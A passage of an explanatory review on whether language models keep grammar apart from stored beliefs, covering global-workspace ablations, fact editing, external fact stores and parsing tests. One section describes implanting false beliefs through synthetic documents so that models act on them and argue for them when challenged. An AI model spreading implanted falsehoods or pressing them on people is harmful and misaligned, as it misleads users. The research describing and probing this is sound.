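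Belief is even less well covered. In Han and colleagues' belief attribution task, the model reads that Ali is in the bakery and sees a candle inside, then has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. The prompt contains everything the model needs to know about Ali's belief, so the model could answer correctly even if it treats that belief as false everywhere else. The tasks about physical objects come closer to testing the model's own beliefs, because it has to supply the knowledge that charcoal absorbs light or that iron chains sink, but they also require inference. Only Hanna and colleagues' two tasks about capitals ask for a stored fact alone. The circuits for these two tasks were distinct from those for both the grammar tasks and the other functional tasks, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to remove facts while preserving language.

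None of these experiments tested encapsulation, since separate sets of neurons can still receive each other's output through the residual stream. Disabling the neurons for reasoning hardly affected the language tasks, but that isn't evidence of encapsulation, because nothing a model believes about the world could help it choose between "the key is" and "the keys are". Caplan's warning about tasks on which beliefs are useless applies here. The sentence about Marta and the telescope would be a better test.

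### Building the division in

Researchers can also build a division into a model instead of waiting for one to emerge, as AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues did in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026). Their model is a variation on the mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through only some of several parallel blocks, called experts. Companies use this design mainly to save computing power, but here the experts have specialities modelled on the brain's. Han and colleagues report that the arrangement preserves the model's ability to reason and makes it easier to interpret and steer.

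With a built-in language expert, researchers testing for encapsulation could skip one of the hardest steps, finding the language component. They would still have to check that the expert handles sentence meaning as well as grammar, and that it had not learned facts of its own in training. A separate language expert would not necessarily be encapsulated, because in the usual design every expert reads from the residual stream. The model's beliefs could therefore influence it as much as they could influence any neuron in an undivided network, unless its designers also limited what it can read.

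## What language survives when a model's internal reasoning is suppressed

Han and colleagues chose a set of tasks and looked for the neurons behind each one. Another approach is to start with a model's unspoken reasoning, remove it wherever it occurs, and see how much of the model's language remains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models.

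The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace it to the psychologist Bernard Baars. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited them to comment on Gurnee and colleagues' paper. On their account, the brain contains many specialised systems that work quickly, in parallel and largely independently. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can access, and can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether Claude experiences anything. They looked for representations that serve the same functions in a model, beginning with those the model could put into words.

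### The Jacobian lens

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool, the Jacobian lens, to detect such unspoken words. It lists the words that the model's activity at a given point makes it more likely to say, immediately or later.

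To build the lens, they picked a layer and a token and calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream there would alter the residual stream at the end of the network, both at that token and at every later one. For tiny changes, the effect amounts to multiplying the change by a grid of numbers, which mathematicians call a Jacobian matrix. They repeated the calculation across a thousand passages, each 128 tokens long, and averaged the results to get one matrix, J, for each layer. To read the model's activity h at that layer, they multiplied it by J and then applied the step with which the model normally turns its final vector into word probabilities:

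word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own table for converting a vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the most probable tokens.

The averaging matters because the same activity can have different effects in different passages. In the prompt about webs, activity that represents a spider pushes the model towards "eight". In a story about a haunted house, it might push the model towards "cobweb". Averaging over a thousand passages should mostly cancel these passage-specific effects and leave "spider", the word that the activity makes more likely in general.

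On the prompt about webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the team swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens therefore often finds something the model uses in its reasoning, though it also misses a lot.

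### The J-space

The lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so adding enough of these directions together can produce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the activity that a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. The rest of the model's activity lies outside the J-space.

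The J-space has interesting contents only in a band of middle layers, from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the lens shows mostly noise, and in later layers it shows mostly the next word the model will write. Even inside the band, the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

About 25 word directions are typically active at once, but they don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. The team had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them the lens showed at each comma. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read showed up anywhere in the band, and only one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 showed up once the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. The model apparently represented the category "animals" through its members.

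### Fourteen tasks without the strongest contents

To suppress the model's reasoning, the team found the ten most active J-space directions at each token and removed the activity along them. They left a word's direction intact if the word was among the intact model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. The heavy version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to close to zero.

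The team then tested the model on fourteen tasks, with an intact Haiku 4.5 for comparison. The table shows twelve of them.

| Held up even under heavy ablation | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) | Answering two-step questions |
| Telling positive from negative sentiment | Translating |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) | Answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
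| Answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | Writing sonnets |
| Picking the odd one out | Summarising |
| | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet |

In the other two tasks, the model answered the same mathematical word problems (GSM8K), either writing out its working or answering straight away. Ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps took the place of the J-space.

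The tasks don't divide into language in the left-hand column and thought in the right-hand column. Translating, summarising and writing sonnets are all uses of language, and they suffered badly. The ablation doesn't separate language from stored facts either, since MMLU and TriviaQA both test what a model knows but are in different columns. This may be because a multiple-choice question only requires the model to recognise the right answer, while a trivia question requires it to produce one.

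The loss of translation is some evidence against the idea that a separate semantic component survived. Translating a sentence requires understanding it, so a model that still understood meaning should have kept at least part of this ability. The model may have understood the sentences and failed only to express them in the other language, but another of the team's experiments suggests that the ablation removed some of the meaning itself. When they asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the J-space before the model answered in Chinese. Swapping "big" for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". So at least some of the word meaning that the model carries from one language to another passes through the J-space.

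The ablation changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary text, like the documents used in training, substantially less than it changed its answers to two-step questions. Where the predictions did change, the intact model had often relied on something it inferred from the whole passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote a fluent and plausible continuation, but a more generic one.

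Gaps in the method make it hard to tell what the surviving abilities depend on. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely", but the team removed only the ten strongest of about 25 active directions. Those ten may well have covered most of the content, since the directions overlap heavily in meaning. The lens also has no single direction for a word that the model splits into several tokens, such as "photosynthesis". A task may therefore have survived because it used reasoning that the ablation missed. The ablation also could have removed little in the first third of the layers, where the J-space is nearly empty. If the model does most of its parsing there, it would be expected to score well on grammar even after the ablation.

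### One piece of information, two uses

The comparison between tasks is also rough because the tasks differ in many ways. The team ran a better-controlled experiment with eight passages, in which every task depended on the same information, the language of the passage. While the model read the question, they swapped the passage's language in the J-space for another, such as Spanish for French.

When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. "Spanish" was present in the J-space in all of these tasks, but the model used it only to name the language or infer something from it.

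The team swapped only the activity at the words of the question, so the model could still detect the Spanish in the passage. This doesn't undermine their conclusion that continuing a text doesn't depend on the J-space's label for its language. But it does mean the model's representation of the passage wasn't entirely French when it wrote Spanish.

A second experiment used the width of a line of text. A model that continues a passage with short lines has to keep track of their length to break them in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and a swap meant to turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the team asked the model for the length of the line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The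 pattern held across eleven passages.

Gurnee and colleagues describe writing Spanish and breaking lines as automatic, and naming the language or the count as flexible. They concede that it isn't always obvious beforehand which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that a model's "automatic" tasks could be defined as those that don't need it. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The finding is informative only where people would have called the task automatic anyway, as they probably would with continuing a text in the same language.

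The paper lists one-step factual recall among the things a model can do without the J-space, but the J-space can still influence the answer. When the team replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model completed "The capital of France is" with "Beijing", and swaps between countries changed the answer in 42 of 48 trials. These findings could both be right, since information in the J-space may be enough to redirect the search for a fact even if the model can also find the fact without it.

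Knowledge of the world also affects how the model understands a sentence when the relevant word is missing from part of the J-space. In one test, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. With the direction for "France" removed from the early part of the band, it could still name the country, but it was about five times as likely to fail when told to name a different one. The model evidently still connected the tower with France and mainly lost the ability to avoid giving the obvious answer.

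### A word halfway between two countries

Global workspace theory predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly. When a faint image is at the threshold of awareness, it tends either to reach awareness fully or not to reach it at all, a process that Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues made an ambiguous word by blending the input vectors of two country names. They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the proportions of the two countries, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

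In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, where the J-space begins to fill, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the mixture changed. The team measured this without the lens, so it supports the claim that something in the model changes at that depth.

The result resembles the findings on "bugs", in which both senses of the word were briefly active before one was selected. But this experiment used a mixture of two countries rather than an ambiguous word, and nothing in the sentence about the sister favours either country. It therefore shows when the model settles on an interpretation, but not whether context or belief helps determine which one. A version with ambiguous words, in which a planted belief favoured one sense, would be more relevant to encapsulation.

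### Reactions that come before the reply

Training a model as an assistant changes what appears in the J-space while it reads. The team tested a model before and after this training, using messages from a user who had taken either 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000, a dangerous one. They applied the lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. After training, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger dose and "safe" for the normal one. Before training, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both.

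The same thing happened in nine messages that mentioned a recent death in passing. During the user's message, words such as "sorry" and "grief" rose to the top of the list much more in the trained assistant than in the earlier version, although both expressed sympathy in their replies. Ten messages about other hazards, such as sanding old paint without a mask, gave similar results.

So the assistant draws on what it has learned about medicine before it has read the whole message. Like the brain's quick response to false sentences about Dutch trains, this is compatible with a language module that passes on its results word by word. The danger words would count against encapsulation only if they changed how the model parsed or interpreted the rest of the message. That is possible, because later tokens can pick up the warning through attention, but the team didn't test it.

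### How this compares with Fodor's division

The J-space resembles Fodor's central systems in some ways. It combines information from the whole text, makes it available for many purposes, and matters most when the model has to reason. Much of the model's other processing runs without it, as Fodor's input systems run without the central systems.

Of the marks of modularity, limited central access has the best support. In people, it means they can say what a sentence meant but not how they parsed it. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept, such as a particular sport, into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. Most of what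 the model represents about a concept therefore contributes almost nothing to its reports.

The same pattern holds for grammar. The team gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared while the model was processing the same passage. The model used the information both times, but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it. Dehaene and Naccache mention a related finding from the same group's earlier work, in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

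Another experiment comes closer to testing encapsulation. The team told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The name of the imagined property usually rose sharply in the J-space. They also trained a probe to detect the real property in activity outside the J-space. The instruction moved the probe's reading by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas real past-tense sentences and real Python moved it by three to six. This resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists however much people want it to stop.

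However, it doesn't test belief, because a model can follow an instruction to imagine something without coming to believe it. Caplan's warning applies here too, because the verb's form already determines whether a sentence is in the past tense. Sentences like the one about Marta and the telescope would be more revealing.

Gurnee and colleagues state that they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of "clearly encapsulated modules that serve specific functions". They didn't test for such modules, so the question is open, but there is some reason to doubt that the processing is encapsulated. Within the band, the model's MLPs amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and certain attention heads specialise in copying J-space content to later tokens. Any language processing in those layers could therefore pick up whatever the J-space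 contains. Global workspace theory predicts this, because it describes a workspace that sends its contents back to the specialised systems. Evidence for a workspace is therefore not evidence that the systems around it are encapsulated in Fodor's sense.

### The invited commentaries

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They go further than the paper does about modules, writing that a distinction between encapsulated modules and a global workspace "appears with training". The experiments support the existence of a workspace much better than the existence of encapsulated modules.

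They also have reservations. People can hold only three or four things in working memory, so a capacity of 25 seemed suspiciously high to them until the experiment with word lists lowered the figure. In their first draft, they objected that the paper hadn't shown ignition, and the team then added the experiment with blended countries. They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own, because its directions run through the same units as everything else, whereas they expect the brain to have cells that specialise in the workspace.

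Of their reservations, the most important for encapsulation is that a transformer lacks the brain's feedback loops. The brain's workspace can influence the systems that first processed a sight or sound. But information in a transformer can't flow back to earlier layers within a single pass, so the J-space can't influence language processing in the first third of the network.

Anthropic published this commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, wrote one. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote the other, which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, whose weights anyone can download.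 Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but Anthropic has released the code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia lets people try it on open models. Researchers could therefore run the fourteen tasks on an open model and add another, such as asking who chased whom in a sentence about a dog and a cat.

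## Changing or removing stored facts while keeping the language

Gurnee and colleagues' ablation removed facts and word meanings together, so it could not show whether a model can lose one and keep the other. Other researchers have made narrower changes by rewriting single facts, training models on false ones, and moving or cutting large numbers of facts out of the weights.

### Rewriting one fact

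In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model stores a fact so that they could rewrite it. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activity from the first run at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, the restored activity must have carried information about where the tower is.

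The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activity at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table that takes the vector for a subject and returns the subject's stored properties.

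They then tried to write a new entry into the table with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). One of an MLP's weight matrices, W, turns a vector k, which represents the Space Needle, into the output Wk. To move the tower to Paris, the team searched for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris", then changed the matrix so that k produces v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

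C describes the vectors that the matrix normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text, and is included to limit the damage to other entries. If we ignore C for simplicity, every other subject receives the change in proportion to its vector's overlap with k. For example, a subject whose vector overlaps with k by a fifth receives a fifth of the change, and one whose vector is at right angles to k receives none.

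In a test on 10,000 facts, the model gave the intended answer 99.8 per cent of the time after editing, compared with 22.2 per cent before.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

This success seemed to confirm that the team had found where the facts were. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If ROME works because it edits the place where a fact is stored, it should work best on facts that tracing locates in the edited layer. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

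rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Edits scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing located many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers tracing results and edit success were hardly related. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

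An edit can therefore override a fact without changing the part of the model that stores it, which fits Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant pathways.

A high rewrite score also doesn't show that the model has acquired a belief. A model that believed the Space Needle was in Paris would leave it out of a walking tour of Seattle. The question of whether edits affect such plans applies to later methods as well as ROME. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists three successors, including AlphaEdit, that rely on the same finding about early and middle MLPs.

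### Training on documents that assume the fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared AlphaEdit with two other ways of implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The other was synthetic document finetuning. For this, a language model took a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true and wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that take the claim for granted. The team then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, each with a marker at the start, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the markers and the web pages, Llama mentioned the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions.

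The 24 false facts ranged from minor news about a golfer to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of the actual 350°F. Without mentioning this claim, the team asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then used another model to classify each answer as consistent with the true or the false temperature.

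AlphaEdit did badly on the indirect tasks, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage AlphaEdit, because it handles short statements about one subject and the team had to break each long description into many of these. But they also tried several variations and reported the best. With both prompting and document training, models used the false facts in the indirect tasks, except for the most implausible claims.

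The team challenged the model on the claim in three ways. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but models trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to convince their opponent. Longer reasoning also made almost no difference in a test of six facts in a different model.

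Probes gave a more mixed result. Ordinary truth probes generally classified implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, whether the claims came from prompts or documents. For a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and looked for any direction that separated false statements from true ones across all subjects. They found one that identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have responded to words for surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

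By the working definition used here, the plausible claims implanted through documents are good candidates for beliefs, because the model answered in line with them across many wordings and used them in inference. The claim about gravity is a weaker candidate, because the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Quine would have expected this difficulty, since someone who gives up a well-connected belief has to adjust many others. The long descriptions of an alternative world are meant to supply those adjustments.

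The main experiments measured belief, not grammar. But the trained models wrote working documents, code and arguments over several turns, so their English can't have gotten much worse, though a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

Each method has a drawback for testing encapsulation. ROME changes one matrix, so researchers know exactly what they have altered, but edits of this type produce shallow beliefs. Training on documents produces deeper beliefs, but it may also change the weights of the semantic component. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which researchers trained a model on synthetic documents while listing the assumed facts in the system prompt, so that it would learn to treat such a list as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, though the model abandoned the beliefs when challenged repeatedly. Researchers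 could switch these beliefs on and off without changing any weights, but the list is still input, so this method can't replace editing in a test of encapsulation.

### Keeping facts outside the network

Researchers can try to keep a network from memorising facts during training, rather than removing them afterwards. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using small models trained from scratch on Wikipedia. A separate model first extracted 54.6 million facts from the text into a database and inserted a lookup before each one. When the text reaches Napoleon's date of birth, the model being trained writes a query for "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", receives "August 15, 1769" and continues the sentence. The team left the retrieved answers out of the training objective, so the model learned to look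 up these facts rather than predict them.

The table compares a model of 382 million parameters with an otherwise identical one trained without lookups. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy of facts in short biographies | Correct completions of factual statements | Average on five "language understanding" tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0 | 52.0 | 37.7 |
| With the database | 31.9 | 58.1 | 37.8 |
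| With the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | Not reported |

The lookups also reduced perplexity by an average of 1.98 across four models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

These results are limited evidence about language. Neither model scored much above the 30.7 expected from guessing on the "language understanding" tests, which consist mostly of questions about common sense and everyday situations, not grammar. Perplexity depends on both factual knowledge and language ability, so a model that can look up Napoleon's birthday will predict the next words better even if its grammar is no better. A smaller experiment with invented authors gives a more useful comparison. Leaving the answers out of training kept the model from learning them, but made no significant difference to how well it learned to predict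 the surrounding text.

With the database off, the network still completed 38.5 per cent of the factual statements. The two smallest of the four models wrote slightly more accurate biographies without the database than their standard versions did. It is hard to say how much the network had memorised, because a model can guess some facts, such as a person's likely nationality, from a name alone.

Deleting facts from the database is easy. After the team removed the entries for five per cent of the invented authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never seen them. Its performance on everything else stayed the same, whereas a leading method that retrains the weights to forget reduced that performance somewhat.

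*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces its predecessor's written queries with vectors. It reports that a version with 360 million parameters has lower perplexity than models trained on 40 times as much data. On a benchmark of short factual questions, that version matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores include the facts the model looks up, so they suggest that a small network can learn enough language to use a large external store, but they don't show what it could do without the store.

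The design of Zhao and colleagues also encapsulates the network from the facts in the database, which can affect it only after a lookup has written them into the text, where they count as input. If only the database stated that Dutch trains carry telescopes, the model could not use this claim when it first read the sentence about Marta. But most of what helps a reader understand sentences, such as what people do with telescopes, is general knowledge that this design leaves in the weights.

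### Cutting out narrowly used weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed memorised material from an existing model, OLMo-2 7B, without specifying which facts to remove. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises as its weights move in a given direction. Suppose moving the weights in one direction adds 1 unit of error on each of 1,000 texts, while moving them in another adds 50 units on a single memorised text and none on the others. The average increase is 1 unit for the first direction and 0.05 for the second. Averaged over many texts, curvature should therefore be high for shared skills and low for material relevant to few texts.

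The team divided the MLPs' weight matrices into components and estimated each one's curvature by multiplying how strongly typical inputs use the component by how strongly the error responds to its output. In three of the model's 32 layers, they edited two of the MLP's three matrices, keeping the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and removing the rest.

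| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Completing memorised historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Trivia questions answered from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia questions with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" | 76.4 | 81.2 |
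| Deciding what a pronoun refers to | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 77.2 | 72.8 |

The two rows on trivia are the most useful because they separate forgetting a fact from failing to understand the question, which most experiments with damaged language models cannot do. The edited model kept 83 per cent of its score when it had to remember the answers and 95 per cent when it could read them in an article. So most of the loss was in recall, and the model could still understand the questions and articles.

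The evidence about grammar is more limited. Guessing would get half of the adjective-order questions right. Measured from that baseline, the score fell from 27.2 points to 22.8, a loss of 16 per cent, which is almost the same proportion as the loss on trivia from memory. But the fall is only 11 of 250 questions and may be partly noise. None of these tests covers grammar as broadly as BLiMP does.

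The curvature method raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, but average perplexity can hide serious damage to language. A rival method, which trained the model to forget particular passages, gave a similar perplexity of 23.59, yet the resulting model often wrote "measure measure measure" when given the start of a memorised passage. The curvature method left more normal prose. A smaller model edited with the curvature method wrote a grammatical sentence that wrongly placed the Dursleys from the Harry Potter books "in the village of Barnsley" instead of at number four, Privet Drive.

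The method apparently separates material by how many texts use it, not by whether it is belief or language. Facts that come up often, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. Arithmetic declined more than most facts. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the arithmetic components hold memorised sums or a fragile procedure for calculating them, and they warn that removed memories may return after further training.

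### Does a name keep its meaning?

These experiments are good evidence of dissociation in one direction, because models still wrote grammatical English after researchers removed or changed particular facts. They don't show that beliefs would survive the loss of language. They also don't show that words kept their meanings, since a new belief about a thing might change what its name means.

ROME partly fixes in advance the boundary between what a name means and what the model believes about the thing named. While searching for the output that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". The edited model should therefore still describe the Space Needle as a tower, but only because the researchers decided that being a tower matters more to the name than being in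 Seattle.

The claim about cakes is a fairer test. A model that says bakers bake cakes at 450°F might have a new belief about baking, or it might now use "450°F" to mean a moderate heat. A change in how it uses the number would not by itself lead it to recommend stricter safety rules or predict that ovens will wear out sooner. Slocum and colleagues found that models generally do draw consequences like these from implanted facts, so by Davidson's reasoning a changed belief is the better explanation.

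Language models may have almost no beliefs about little-known people. When Zhao and colleagues asked their models for a biography of Ko Itakura, a Japanese footballer, one standard model described an ancient settlement and another described an album by the singer Koda Kumi. Both wrote reasonably fluent English, but it is doubtful that the name referred to the footballer in either text. The versions with lookups described a footballer but got some details of his career wrong.

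In these versions, the footballer's name works like the label on a file. Researchers could change his club or date of birth, and the name would still lead to the same file. This is close to Fodor's view that a word's connection to a thing doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. But the file is about the footballer only because of what people wrote about him. If someone replaced every entry with facts about a settlement, the model would in effect be using the name for a settlement.

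### Removing everything about dogs

The word "dog" is a harder case than a footballer's name, because no single file holds the model's information about dogs. None of these experiments came close to removing that information. The database of Zhao and colleagues contains facts about particular people, places and works, and their models kept general knowledge in the weights. The cut made by Merullo and colleagues left common facts intact, and facts about dogs are presumably among the most common. Merullo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues on erasing whole concepts from a model's weights, and that method would be more relevant here.

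"Everything believed about dogs" also needs a definition. Under the rule suggested earlier, "Dogs bark" is a belief, because someone who rejected it could go on using "dog" as before. "Dogs are animals" is arguably part of the word's meaning, so removing it would remove some of the meaning too. An atomist like Fodor would say that even this claim could be removed without changing the meaning, as long as the word stayed connected to actual dogs. But a model trained only on text is connected to dogs only through what people have written about them, so it is hard to see what would maintain the connection once every stored claim had been removed.

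A model that lost every claim about dogs would probably keep the grammar of the word "dog". Models can form the plural of "trult", a word that refers to nothing, and a reader can tell who ran away in "The trult chased the cat" without knowing what a trult is. The model could treat "dog" in the same way. But it probably wouldn't keep the word's full meaning, because it would have lost what distinguishes a dog from a wolf or a trult.

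Researchers could remove claims about dogs in stages to measure how gradual the loss is. After each stage, they could test whether the model still uses "dog" grammatically, can tell who chased whom in a sentence and, if it handles images, can match the word to a picture. If matching got slightly worse with every claim removed, whatever its content, that would be evidence against a boundary between meaning and belief in the network. If the model could lose the claims that dogs bark, have tails and like bones with little effect, but failed at matching as soon as it lost the claim that dogs are animals, that last claim would be functioning like part of the word's meaning.

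## Does plausibility affect how a model parses a sentence?

In "We met the owner of the company that was sold yesterday", the last four words could describe the owner or the company. Readers rarely notice the ambiguity because they know that companies are sold far more often than owners. An encapsulated parser couldn't use that knowledge and would have to leave the choice to a later process. McGee and Blank (2024) give this example in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, which reports a direct test of encapsulation in two models, whereas experiments that disable neurons or remove facts can show only whether one ability can be lost without the other.

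### Attention heads that follow grammar

McGee and Blank reasoned that if any part of a transformer processes grammar in isolation, it is probably an attention head. For each word, a head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each word it can access, then mixes in information from those words in proportion to their weights. In some heads, the weights follow a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. They studied GPT-2 small, whose heads can access only earlier words, and BERT, which learned to fill in missing words and whose heads can access words on both sides. Each model has 144 heads.

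To find the specialised heads, the team used sentences that a parsing program had labelled with grammatical relations. For each relation, they counted how often each head gave its largest weight to the grammatically correct word, and kept the head with the highest score. Since a direct object often comes two words after its verb, a head could score fairly well by always picking the word at a fixed distance, so the team used that strategy's success rate as a baseline. BERT's best head for direct objects was right 86 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 40 per cent. The heads for subjects beat their baselines by much less, at 61 per cent against 46 in BERT and 67 against 49 in GPT-2.

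### The guide and the sculpture

The team then wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each relation, such as "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". Both have the same grammar, but the second is implausible. It contains a lure, "sculpture", which would make a sensible direct object but is the indirect object. If the head were encapsulated, it should link the direct object to "showed" equally strongly in both sentences.

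In six of seven cases, the link was weaker in the implausible sentence. The table gives each difference as a t value, the average difference divided by its standard error. Dividing t by the square root of 50 gives a rough effect size in standard deviations of the within-pair difference.

| Model | Relation | Head's score (%) | Baseline (%) | Drop in weight (t) | Rough effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
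| BERT | Direct object | 86.5 | 39.8 | 3.64 | 0.5 |
| BERT | Subject | 60.9 | 46.5 | 5.01 | 0.7 |
| BERT | Object of a preposition | 82.0 | 34.7 | 8.60 | 1.2 |
| BERT | Indirect object | 77.1 | 46.3 | −1.37 (not significant) | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 | Direct object | 81.6 | 40.6 | 6.35 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2 | Subject | 66.9 | 48.7 | 3.73 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | Object of a preposition | 76.6 | 34.6 | 2.88 | 0.4 |

Most of these effects are moderate to large. The analysis allowed for how common each word is, since rare words might attract different weights.

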